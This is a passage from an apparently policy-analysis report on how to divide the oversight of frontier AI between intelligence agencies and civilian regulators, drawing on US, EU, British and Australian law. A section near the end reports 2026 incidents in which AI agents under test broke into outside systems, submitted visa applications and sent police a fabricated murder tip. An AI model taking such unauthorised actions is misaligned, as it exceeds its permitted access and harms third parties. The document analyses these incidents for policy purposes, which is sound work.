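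Democrats also disagree on who should regulate, so the choice between a security department and a civilian agency doesn't follow party lines. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a new federal agency.

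### States without spies

While Congress debates, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says the July bill's clause on state law is aimed at all three laws.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

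The department has no intelligence agency supporting it, but it has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017. It asks whether a bank encrypts its data and requires employees to use a second login factor, and it has fined companies that misled it about these practices. An official can do this job well without knowing which foreign intelligence service is attacking the bank.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that requires outside audits, and DLA Piper considers it the closest parallel to the federal plan for outside assessors. The law should eventually provide the first American evidence on whether mandatory audits of frontier developers find anything the companies missed.

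Some state politicians would accept a division of labour with Washington. Utah representative Doug Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This would leave consumer harms to the bodies that already deal with them, and the federal regulator would handle the risks for which secret intelligence is most useful.

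### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the fullest working example of civilian regulation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models and change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which avoids the problem with the FRONTIER Act's one-way rule. Systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so the law fits the argument from breadth much better than the American bill does.

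Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties for a single continuing violation, at $1 million a day, would take well over a year to reach a similar amount.

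The company gets a hearing before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Four months is too short to judge how well the system works.

The Commission has already asked developers about their security practices, and it can order a company to keep foreign spies out. But the AI Act, like the EU treaties, leaves national security to the member states. The Commission has no intelligence service of its own and no right to learn which spies are targeting a company. The EU has a small centre that analyses intelligence, but national governments choose what to send it, and the treaties let them withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

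### Checking defences against an intelligence service

A regulator in this position can still read the access logs, ask who is able to copy the weights, and check whether the company removes former employees' accounts. RAND's measures for its lower security levels are public, and an inspector with ordinary technical training could verify many of them. These checks are worth making because attackers often use ordinary weaknesses, as they did at Colonial Pipeline.

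The regulator can also have specialists test a company's security by simulating an attack. EU law requires the most important banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, with specialists using known attackers' methods against the bank's live systems. The specialists can use threat intelligence from private firms, so the bank's supervisor doesn't need an intelligence agency. Frontier developers could undergo the same kind of test.

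This works less well against the most capable states. RAND's experts think most of those states' best attacks never become public, and a private firm can't imitate a method it has never seen. Suppose a foreign service has found a way to read data from a widely used server chip. A developer could pass its audit, satisfy the Commission and defeat the hired attackers while the service copied its weights. The regulator would have certified the company as secure, even though the NSA might know about the flaw.

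That is worse than no certificate if the company relaxes or the government relies on it. The developer's own framework may not help either. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a company names the attackers its security is meant to stop, which must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The Commission can question a company that leaves out foreign intelligence services, but it would struggle to show from its own knowledge that one was targeting that company.

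Defenders of civilian regulation can point to nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a civilian body, but it keeps a partly secret description of the attackers a power station must be able to repel, which it reviews with the help of intelligence agencies. It stages mock attacks at least every three years to test the guards. A regulator for frontier AI could hire staff with security clearances and do much the same. But hackers can adopt a new method within days, whereas methods of attacking a power station with guns and explosives change slowly, so the AI regulator would need to update its description far more often. Each update would depend on what the intelligence agencies were willing to share.

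## The case for dividing the work by function

A civilian regulator can inspect a developer's defences, but it needs intelligence agencies to tell it what those defences must withstand. Supporters of dividing the work would therefore give each task to the body whose powers and habits suit it.

National-security agencies and civilian regulators have different powers and working habits. The NSA can intercept a foreign officer's messages and a regulator can fine an AI company, but neither has the other's power. Intelligence analysts learn to act on incomplete evidence and protect its source, because a warning that waits for proof or a hearing may come too late. A regulator's lawyers learn to publish the rule, gather evidence and let the company answer before fining it, because a fine based on an analyst's hunch would be unfair.

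Applying this principle to the eight functions and to American agencies gives roughly the allocation below. "Regulator" here means a civilian body with binding powers over frontier developers, which Congress has not yet created.

| Function | Lead | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | NSA | FBI, CISA, AI companies | It collects intelligence abroad and knows how much it can safely reveal |
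| Help during an intrusion | FBI | CISA, NSA, private security firms | It has investigators around the country and doesn't enforce the security rules the victim may have broken |
| Classified testing | NSA for hacking, Energy Department for nuclear risk | CAISI | Testers need secrets to interpret the results |
| Standard-setting | Regulator | CAISI, with advice from the NSA | Companies and the public can comment on a published draft |
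| Audit | Regulator | Licensed private auditors, NSA and CISA attack teams | Most checks need access to the company, not to secrets |
| Incident reporting | Regulator | FBI, CISA | Somebody must be able to penalise a company that stays silent |
| Licensing | Regulator | CAISI, NSA, Energy Department | A company whose model an official blocks needs reasons and an appeal |
| Enforcement | Regulator | Justice Department | A court must be able to examine the evidence |

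Incident reporting is the hardest function to assign, because one report can help the FBI chase an intruder and the regulator prove a violation. Testing also involves both kinds of work, since finding out whether a model can break into a power station is a security task, but stopping the company from releasing it is regulation.

### The American memorandum of 2024

On 24 October 2024, President Biden set up something close to the security half of this allocation through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CAISI became the government's primary contact for AI developers, according to Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024).

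CAISI would run voluntary, unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risk and report to the President every year, according to the American Institute of Physics. Biden also gave the NSA's AI centre 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of models' hacking ability and told CAISI to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release (DLA Piper, 2024).

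A company could therefore deal mainly with one civilian office, which would bring in the specialists. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously endanger the public, CAISI would report the finding to the developer. Biden also made intelligence on foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority and told agencies to warn developers promptly.

CAISI and its British counterpart had published tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model by the end of 2024. But the companies took part voluntarily, and Biden gave nobody the job of auditing or fining them. We can therefore learn something from the memorandum about how security agencies might work with a technical evaluator, but very little about how they would work with a regulator.

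President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says it burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither criticism is about which agency should test for which danger.

Trump's replacement for Biden's memorandum is nonetheless much vaguer about who deals with companies. Biden addressed his memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, among others. Trump dropped the secretary from the recipients and mentioned neither the Commerce Department nor CAISI. The four officials who must form partnerships with AI companies all come from defence, intelligence or energy. Agencies must "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

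CAISI has kept testing models under its own agreements, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department had already named it the industry's main contact for testing. So part of Biden's division of the work survives in practice, but a Commerce announcement doesn't bind the NSA. Trump also ordered a classified annex that may divide it in more detail, though a company whose staff lack clearances couldn't read the annex.

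### Two British models

Britain has written a fuller division into law. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires telecoms companies to identify and reduce the risks to their networks. Ministers set out specific measures in regulations and a code of practice, which draw heavily on technical work by the NCSC, the cybersecurity arm of GCHQ. Ofcom checks whether companies comply, and can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a company up to 10 per cent of its turnover. The NCSC gives Ofcom technical advice but cannot fine companies.

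The Act gives ministers a separate power for threats that ordinary rules don't cover. If national security requires it, a minister can order telecoms companies to limit or remove a particular supplier's equipment. In October 2022 the government used this power to order operators to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A minister who answers to Parliament issued the order, after the NCSC, an intelligence body, had advised that American sanctions would force Huawei to use components whose security Britain could no longer vouch for.

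The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply a similar division to energy, transport, water, health care and some digital services. Each sector has its own regulator, which can impose fines of up to £17 million. The NCSC says it is not a regulator, but it maintains the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of 14 principles for judging an organisation's defences. Each regulator decides how fully the companies in its sector must meet them. The water regulator, for example, can use the NCSC's principles instead of writing its own, while still judging for itself what a small water company can afford.

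The British government reviewed the 2018 regulations in 2020 and 2022, and concluded that they had led organisations to improve their security. It also found that regulators needed stronger skills and more resources, and that reporting thresholds were so high that many significant incidents never reached a regulator. The reviews relied heavily on self-reports from companies and regulators. They also had no comparison group in which one body did everything, so they can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

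The telecoms law is harder to judge because some of the code's deadlines run until 2028. Ofcom also had the advantage of almost two decades regulating telecoms companies before it took on these duties. A regulator for frontier AI would have to learn about the industry and build a relationship with the intelligence agencies at the same time.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

The United States offers more cases, though most don't involve an intelligence agency. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, compares seven regimes, from nuclear power to payment cards, that make private organisations protect something dangerous or sensitive. (One of its tables lists eight.) The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

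They found that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, reliable checks and consequences for failure. If one of these is weak, companies comply less. For example, the Pentagon at first let its contractors certify their own security, and a 2019 audit found contractors without multifactor login. The health department struggled to enforce its rules on patient data because its investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60, while complaints and breaches rose.

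Despite its security mission, the Department of Homeland Security wasn't a diligent regulator of chemical plants either. It ran the rules for protecting them from theft and sabotage, but a 2020 review found that it hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. Some plant operators thought the standards no longer applied to them. This supports the argument about habits, although the health department's record shows that civilian bodies can neglect their rules too.

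Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produced the best security, because too little public data exists. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their study is therefore more useful for designing a regime than for predicting how much it would improve safety.

They sketch four models for AI:

- Mandatory standards. Congress turns CAISI into a regulator inside the Commerce Department. It sets security requirements that rise with the computing power used in training.
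- Conditions on federal sales. A developer that wants federal agencies to use its models needs an authorisation, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data.
- Industry certification. Developers form a consortium that writes standards and certifies members. Nobody has to join, but those who do must accept its decisions.
- Voluntary collaboration. Companies choose their own practices, and the government helps with standards, intelligence, attack testing and staff vetting. The current American arrangement is closest to this.

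The mandatory model comes closest to a division by function. Teams from the NSA or CISA could attack a developer's systems, much as foreign hackers would, and report the results to the regulator. The regulator would then give the developer a repair plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, and the regulator could halt training.

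Mitch and colleagues expect this model to achieve the highest security and impose the heaviest burden. Even so, its performance standards aim for roughly SL3 and SL4 on RAND's five-level scale, which would not stop a leading state's top-priority operations. Only the federal-sales model extends to SL5, and it does so only for developers whose AI models handle secret government data.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) divides the work along similar lines. Regulators or outside auditors would assess the risk of a training run, and companies might turn to intelligence agencies for help reaching SL4 and SL5. Belfield would also make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on following the rules, which would give civilian regulators a sanction that matters even to a company rich enough to ignore a fine.

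### Licensed private auditors

Private bodies licensed by the government could carry out the audits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer could choose to submit to oversight by one of them, and in return the law would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

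Suppose a fraudster uses a certified company's model to empty a pensioner's bank account. The pensioner could still sue the fraudster, but generally not the developer. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that protection might be worth a demanding audit. The private body would assess the whole company, not just individual models, because developers update their models so often that a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. It could therefore examine who has access to the weights as well as what a model can do.

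California considered a version of this idea in 2025. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that May. Congress has since considered a stricter version, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor.

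Competition between auditors could produce better methods, but it could also reward the least demanding auditors. Ball recognises this danger and proposes safeguards against it. Certificates can mislead even without corruption, as they have in the payment-card industry. Mitch and colleagues report that researchers found some of the tools used to check merchants' networks missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates.

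Governments can reduce the conflict of interest by changing who chooses and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In their experiment, a central fund paid the auditors, who were assigned to factories at random and knew that someone might recheck their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is simpler than judging an AI company's defences, but auditors would face similar incentives in both cases.

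OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework proposed that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI would certify other private assessors to examine areas such as companies' security and their internal use of powerful models. Security agencies would lend CAISI staff and data and help it gain access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

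CAISI couldn't block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, so it might lose customers if it ignored a bad result. OpenAI also wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their transparency, reporting and safety obligations. As a developer, OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping control of its own releases and in replacing state laws on the same risks with a single national framework, as it proposes.

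### One weakness, five views of it

A hypothetical case shows how divided work might run. An auditor visits a frontier developer and finds that any of 40 engineers can copy the model weights without anyone else's approval, although the published standard requires two people to approve each copy. The same week, the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has bought the password of one of those engineers.

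| Body | What it learns | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | One engineer can copy the weights alone | The full finding, to the company and the regulator |
| NSA | A foreign service has the password and wants the weights | A warning without its source, to the FBI for the company, and a note that the danger is immediate, to a regulator's official with a clearance |
| FBI | The company's logs show two logins from a suspicious address | Technical details, to the NSA and CISA |
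| Company | The audit finding, the warning and the contents of its own logs | An incident report, to the regulator |
| Regulator | The audit finding, the incident report and the NSA's note | A repair order, to the company, and a description of the weakness, to the NSA |

If the regulator and the NSA didn't talk to each other, each could make a reasonable mistake. The regulator might call the missing approval a moderate problem and allow 90 days to fix it. The NSA might think a new password had solved the problem, without knowing that the spies need only one more engineer's login to try again. Once both have the NSA's note and the description of the weakness, they can see that the company has to change its approval system within days.

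The regulator orders the repair. The NSA has no power to do so, and the auditor can only report. The order is based on the published two-person rule and the auditor's finding, both of which the company can read and dispute. The intelligence affects only the deadline. To avoid an argument over secret evidence, the standard could allow the regulator to demand an urgent repair whenever weights are exposed, whether or not it knows of an attacker.

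The FBI also has to decide what to do with anything the company admits while asking for help. A limited-use rule could keep the admission out of a penalty case. The regulator would still have the auditor's report, because it didn't come from the company's request for help.

This arrangement works because the company has broken a rule. If the spies were instead using a secret flaw in its server chips, the regulator would have nothing to enforce. The NSA could warn the company, which might decide that replacing thousands of chips was too expensive. A power like the one British ministers used against Huawei would let the government order the company to replace them. In the United States, Congress would have to decide who could give such an order and how the company could challenge it.

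### Gaps and duplicate demands

Critics of divided work say that no agency covers some important problems, while companies have to answer the same questions several times. Some people interviewed by Mitch and colleagues similarly complained that there were so many government contact points that companies were unsure whom to call, and that some of the information companies received was irrelevant or had no practical use.

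Duplication is a serious problem in cybersecurity more generally. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. A single company would face only some of them, but each can have its own deadline and definition of an incident. An AI company that sells to banks, hospitals and the military could spend the first day of an intrusion working out which reports it has to file.

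One remedy is to put people from different agencies on the same team. In November 2024, CAISI set up a task force on the national security risks of AI with staff from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. A tester who finds that a model can exploit a particular router can then ask a colleague from the NSA whether anyone is attacking that router. Joint teams are less suitable for enforcement, since an official who has helped a company may be reluctant to investigate it, and the company may be reluctant to give access to an official who could later investigate it.

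Written agreements can settle in advance who tells whom, and how quickly. Ofcom and the NCSC, for example, have set out publicly how they work together on telecoms security. For frontier AI, an agreement could require the NSA to tell the regulator within a day if it learns that a foreign service is targeting a developer's weights, and could name the officials with clearances who would receive the warning. Such an agreement would have prevented both mistakes in the invented case. But agencies can ignore an agreement that only they can enforce, particularly after a change of leadership, so Congress might have to put the most important duties into a statute.

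A single point of contact would help companies most directly. Mitch and colleagues describe how it could work during a campaign of fraudulent emails against AI companies. Intelligence agencies write a declassified warning, and the contact office sends it to every company. The companies search their systems and report back even if they find nothing, because a negative result shows intelligence analysts where the campaign hasn't reached. The office removes the companies' names, combines the results and sends them to the intelligence agencies, which can then give more detail to the companies that found something.

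The choice of office involves a trade-off. CAISI knows the companies and their models, but Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA might handle intelligence better. Whichever office Congress chose would need enough staff with clearances to understand the warnings it passed on, or it would only add a step between the analyst and the company.

Britain may reduce duplicate reporting without making one office the sole recipient. Under the cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025, a company would report a serious incident to its regulator and the NCSC at the same time, with a first notice due within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The company would write one account instead of two, but it could no longer report such an incident to the NCSC without telling the regulator.

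## Will companies be open with a body that can punish them?

An engineer who finds an intruder in her company's network can help other companies most by describing everything she knows, including the mistake that let the intruder in. That mistake may also have broken a security rule. If the body that warns other companies can also fine hers, her company's lawyers have a reason to hold her report until they have checked every sentence.

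Supporters of dividing the work conclude that the body receiving threat reports should have no power to punish the companies that send them. Opponents think companies hide bad news under any arrangement, so a government gains more from requiring reports by law than it loses in candor. Older fields have tried several ways to get candid reports without giving up enforcement.

### The American law of 2015

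The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share two kinds of information with each other and with the government. A "cyber threat indicator" describes an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a server that sends out malicious code. A "defensive measure" is a way to detect or block an attack. Before sharing either, a company must remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat.

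The company gets a good deal of legal protection in return. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists exemptions from antitrust liability and freedom-of-information laws, as well as protection for legal privilege and trade secrets. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026), the Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities or bring an enforcement case over them. Officials may still use the information when they write general cybersecurity rules.

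Suppose a bank tells the government that hackers came in through a mail server it had forgotten to patch. Its supervisor can't base a fine on that message. But the bank must still notify the supervisor separately within 36 hours, and the supervisor can send an inspector to look at the server.

The Act fits AI companies less well than it fits banks. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service. People who use fake accounts and proxies to distill a company's model are probably doing more than that, but a cautious lawyer might not want to risk the company's antitrust protection on that reading.

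Congress has also made the protection hard to rely on. The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January, and renewed it retroactively on 3 February 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026, and it was still in force at the start of that month.

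The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a government funding bill that might include the defence bill, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

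The lapses are a rough test of how much companies need the protection. The 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But it lasted only six weeks, and companies may have assumed that Congress would renew the Act.

Evidence from the years when the Act was in force is mixed too. Wiley Rein credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies, but doesn't show that those companies would have kept quiet without it. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large federal contributor stopped sending data. The legal protection didn't change during that period. Such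 protection can remove one reason for companies to stay silent, but they also have to think sharing is worth the effort.

### Australia's limited-use rule

In 2021 the head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence agency, told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that had been hacked and had responded to the agency's offer of help by bringing in lawyers. Two weeks into the incident the ASD could still give only general advice, and three months later hackers got in again. The ASD had no power to fine anyone, but companies worried that it might pass their admissions to a body that did.

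Parliament responded in November 2024 with a limited-use rule. It covers what a victim voluntarily tells the ASD or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who manages the government's response to major incidents. Both can use the information to help the victim and warn others, and can share it within government for similar purposes. Nobody may use it to investigate or take action against the victim for a civil or regulatory breach, and it is not admissible against the victim in most proceedings. The rule doesn't block criminal investigations.

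Australian officials have stressed that this protection isn't a "safe harbour", meaning immunity. A privacy regulator can't get the facts through the ASD, but it can still demand them from the company under its own powers and seek a penalty for what it finds.

The ASD responded to more than 1,200 incidents in the year to June 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. The rule was in force for only about seven months of that year, and more attacks would also have raised the count, so we can infer almost nothing about candour from the figure. Better measures would be how soon victims call and how much they reveal on the first day.

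### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so in 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power over pilots.

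A pilot who makes a mistake, such as straying into restricted airspace, can report it to NASA on a form. An analyst may phone with questions, then returns the strip with the pilot's name as proof of filing. NASA removes identifying details and can add the report to a public database. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot filed within ten days, didn't act deliberately and has a clean record for the previous five years. Accidents and crimes aren't protected, and airlines must report accidents to a separate federal investigator.

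A pilot therefore has something to gain from reporting. The 2015 Act and the Australian rule promise only that a report won't make matters worse.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. Flying has increased since 1976 and an online form has made reporting easier, so the separation can't explain all of this. Still, the regulator itself decided it would learn more if pilots reported their mistakes to another organization.

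The system's anonymity would be difficult to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so people in the industry would know which company was behind an anonymous account of an escaped AI agent. Waiving the penalty for companies that report promptly would be easier.

### What the companies' own agents did

In 2026, AI companies' agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) repeatedly got into or misused other people's systems during internal tests, so the companies had failures of their own to admit.

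| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | The public, on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September |
| Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | The police, on 7 October |
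| Claude submitted 20 US visa applications | May and August | Late September | The State Department, on 8 October |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on that incident. The year of the visa applications is somewhat uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, but MeriTalk (2026), citing the *New York Times*, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. The State Department didn't process any of them, and a spam filter caught the murder tip before detectives saw it.

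Embarrassing incidents at one company led to discoveries at others. The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review earlier tests, which is how it found the Medicare breach. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

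Anthropic later found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. A wider search then found the visa forms and the false tip.

Judging by the published dates, much of the delay came from not looking. A duty to report wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the duty begins only when the company knows of a problem, it might discourage the company from searching, so lawmakers would also need to require companies to monitor what agents do during tests.

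The Medicare case also involved the other kind of delay. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI noticed and 29 afterwards. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The Australian government then lost some time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that staff read the email on 11 September, told the ASD on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September.

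The email was also wrong about credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its statement of 28 September, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may well have learned more in between, but early notice is valuable only if the company keeps correcting it. A security team relying on the email would have had little reason to change its passwords.

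On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six reports, none of them about Medicare. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The owner of an affected system needs to know at once, even when it makes sense to delay a public announcement until the vulnerability is fixed.

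Nobody has shown that fear of a penalty caused these delays, but the responses to the disclosures give the next company reason to fear one. The Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force described Anthropic's incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*.

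The existing protections would probably not have helped either company. Australia's rule protects victims who talk to the ASD or the Coordinator, but OpenAI was responsible for the intrusion and wrote to Services Australia. The American Act shields lawful activities from regulators, and breaking into someone's server is unlikely to count as lawful.

### Which body should have heard first?

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". It involved no foreign service for an intelligence agency to trace. The model wasn't on sale and the people affected weren't OpenAI's customers, so it wasn't an ordinary product fault either, and a consumer regulator might never have received a complaint.

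But the owner of a breached system has to find the hole, close it and check what has changed, whether the intruder was a spy or a badly supervised test. The first report should therefore go to the owner and, if there was a network break-in, to the national cyber agency as well. In Australia that is the ASD, which would have understood OpenAI's email faster than Services Australia did. The murder tip involved no break-in, so telling the police would have been enough.

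The incident happened because OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and the model could reach live government websites. Neither the ASD nor Services Australia supervises how OpenAI tests its models. A second, fuller report on the cause should go to a body that does, but most countries have not yet created such a regulator.

Australian officials hadn't settled any of this in advance. On 19 September someone in the responsible minister's office texted Services Australia's security chief to ask whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. He replied that it hadn't, because it had focused first on verifying and containing the incident. A briefing for the minister the day before had said the breach had no regulatory implications. The government is now considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

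California's SB 53 already requires developers to notify the state of safety incidents (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). The reports go to the state's emergency services office and the attorney general brings any case, so the office that receives the reports does not prosecute. However, the duty is mostly limited to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably doesn't cover a model that copies health statistics.

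### An intelligence chief as "cop on the beat"

The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures on 9 October by telling companies that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional". It warned that it would not tolerate late reports but named no penalty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the force also did not explain how it would check whether companies complied.

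Clayton, who heads the force, went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat" and is making AI companies address any harm. MeriTalk reports that he gave the visa applications as an example of why the force is considering mandatory reporting. He also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

This is how a regulator talks, and Clayton used to be one. But he now oversees the intelligence agencies that want AI companies to tell them about foreign spies. In the same interview, he called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and the government. A company's lawyer might reasonably wonder whether an admission made to an intelligence analyst would reach enforcement officials, since both answer to Clayton.

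Clayton has also cited aviation as a model, saying that the government promoted both flying and safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. To follow that example, he could keep reports of serious incidents mandatory, as aviation does for accidents, and have a body with no power over AI companies collect reports of lesser mistakes. CAISI might suit that role for now, because it can't punish anyone.

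Congress has considered proposals that would make CAISI less suitable as a body for companies to be open with. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have sent CAISI incident reports and the results of twice-yearly audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would also have renewed the 2015 Act through fiscal 2035. So the sponsors wanted to encourage companies to be open about hackers while also collecting evidence of the companies' own failings.

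The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. The department could share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate. Companies could correct their first report later, which would suit a case like Medicare. But a company may be less frank in that first report if it expects the FBI to read it.

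### Is compulsion worth some loss of candour?

The best reason to make reporting compulsory is that voluntary reporting works least well for the most damaging incidents. A company will readily share the address of a hostile server, but it has much less reason to disclose that its own AI agent has broken into a hospital, especially if nobody else has noticed.

Requiring companies to report can increase the number of reports they make, even to a body that can punish them. In February 2018 Australia began requiring companies to report serious breaches of personal data to its privacy regulator, which can seek penalties in court. The regulator received 964 notifications in the year from April 2018, about eight times as many as in the year before, when reporting was voluntary. But the increase doesn't show how frank the companies were, since a company can meet a deadline with a short, guarded report.

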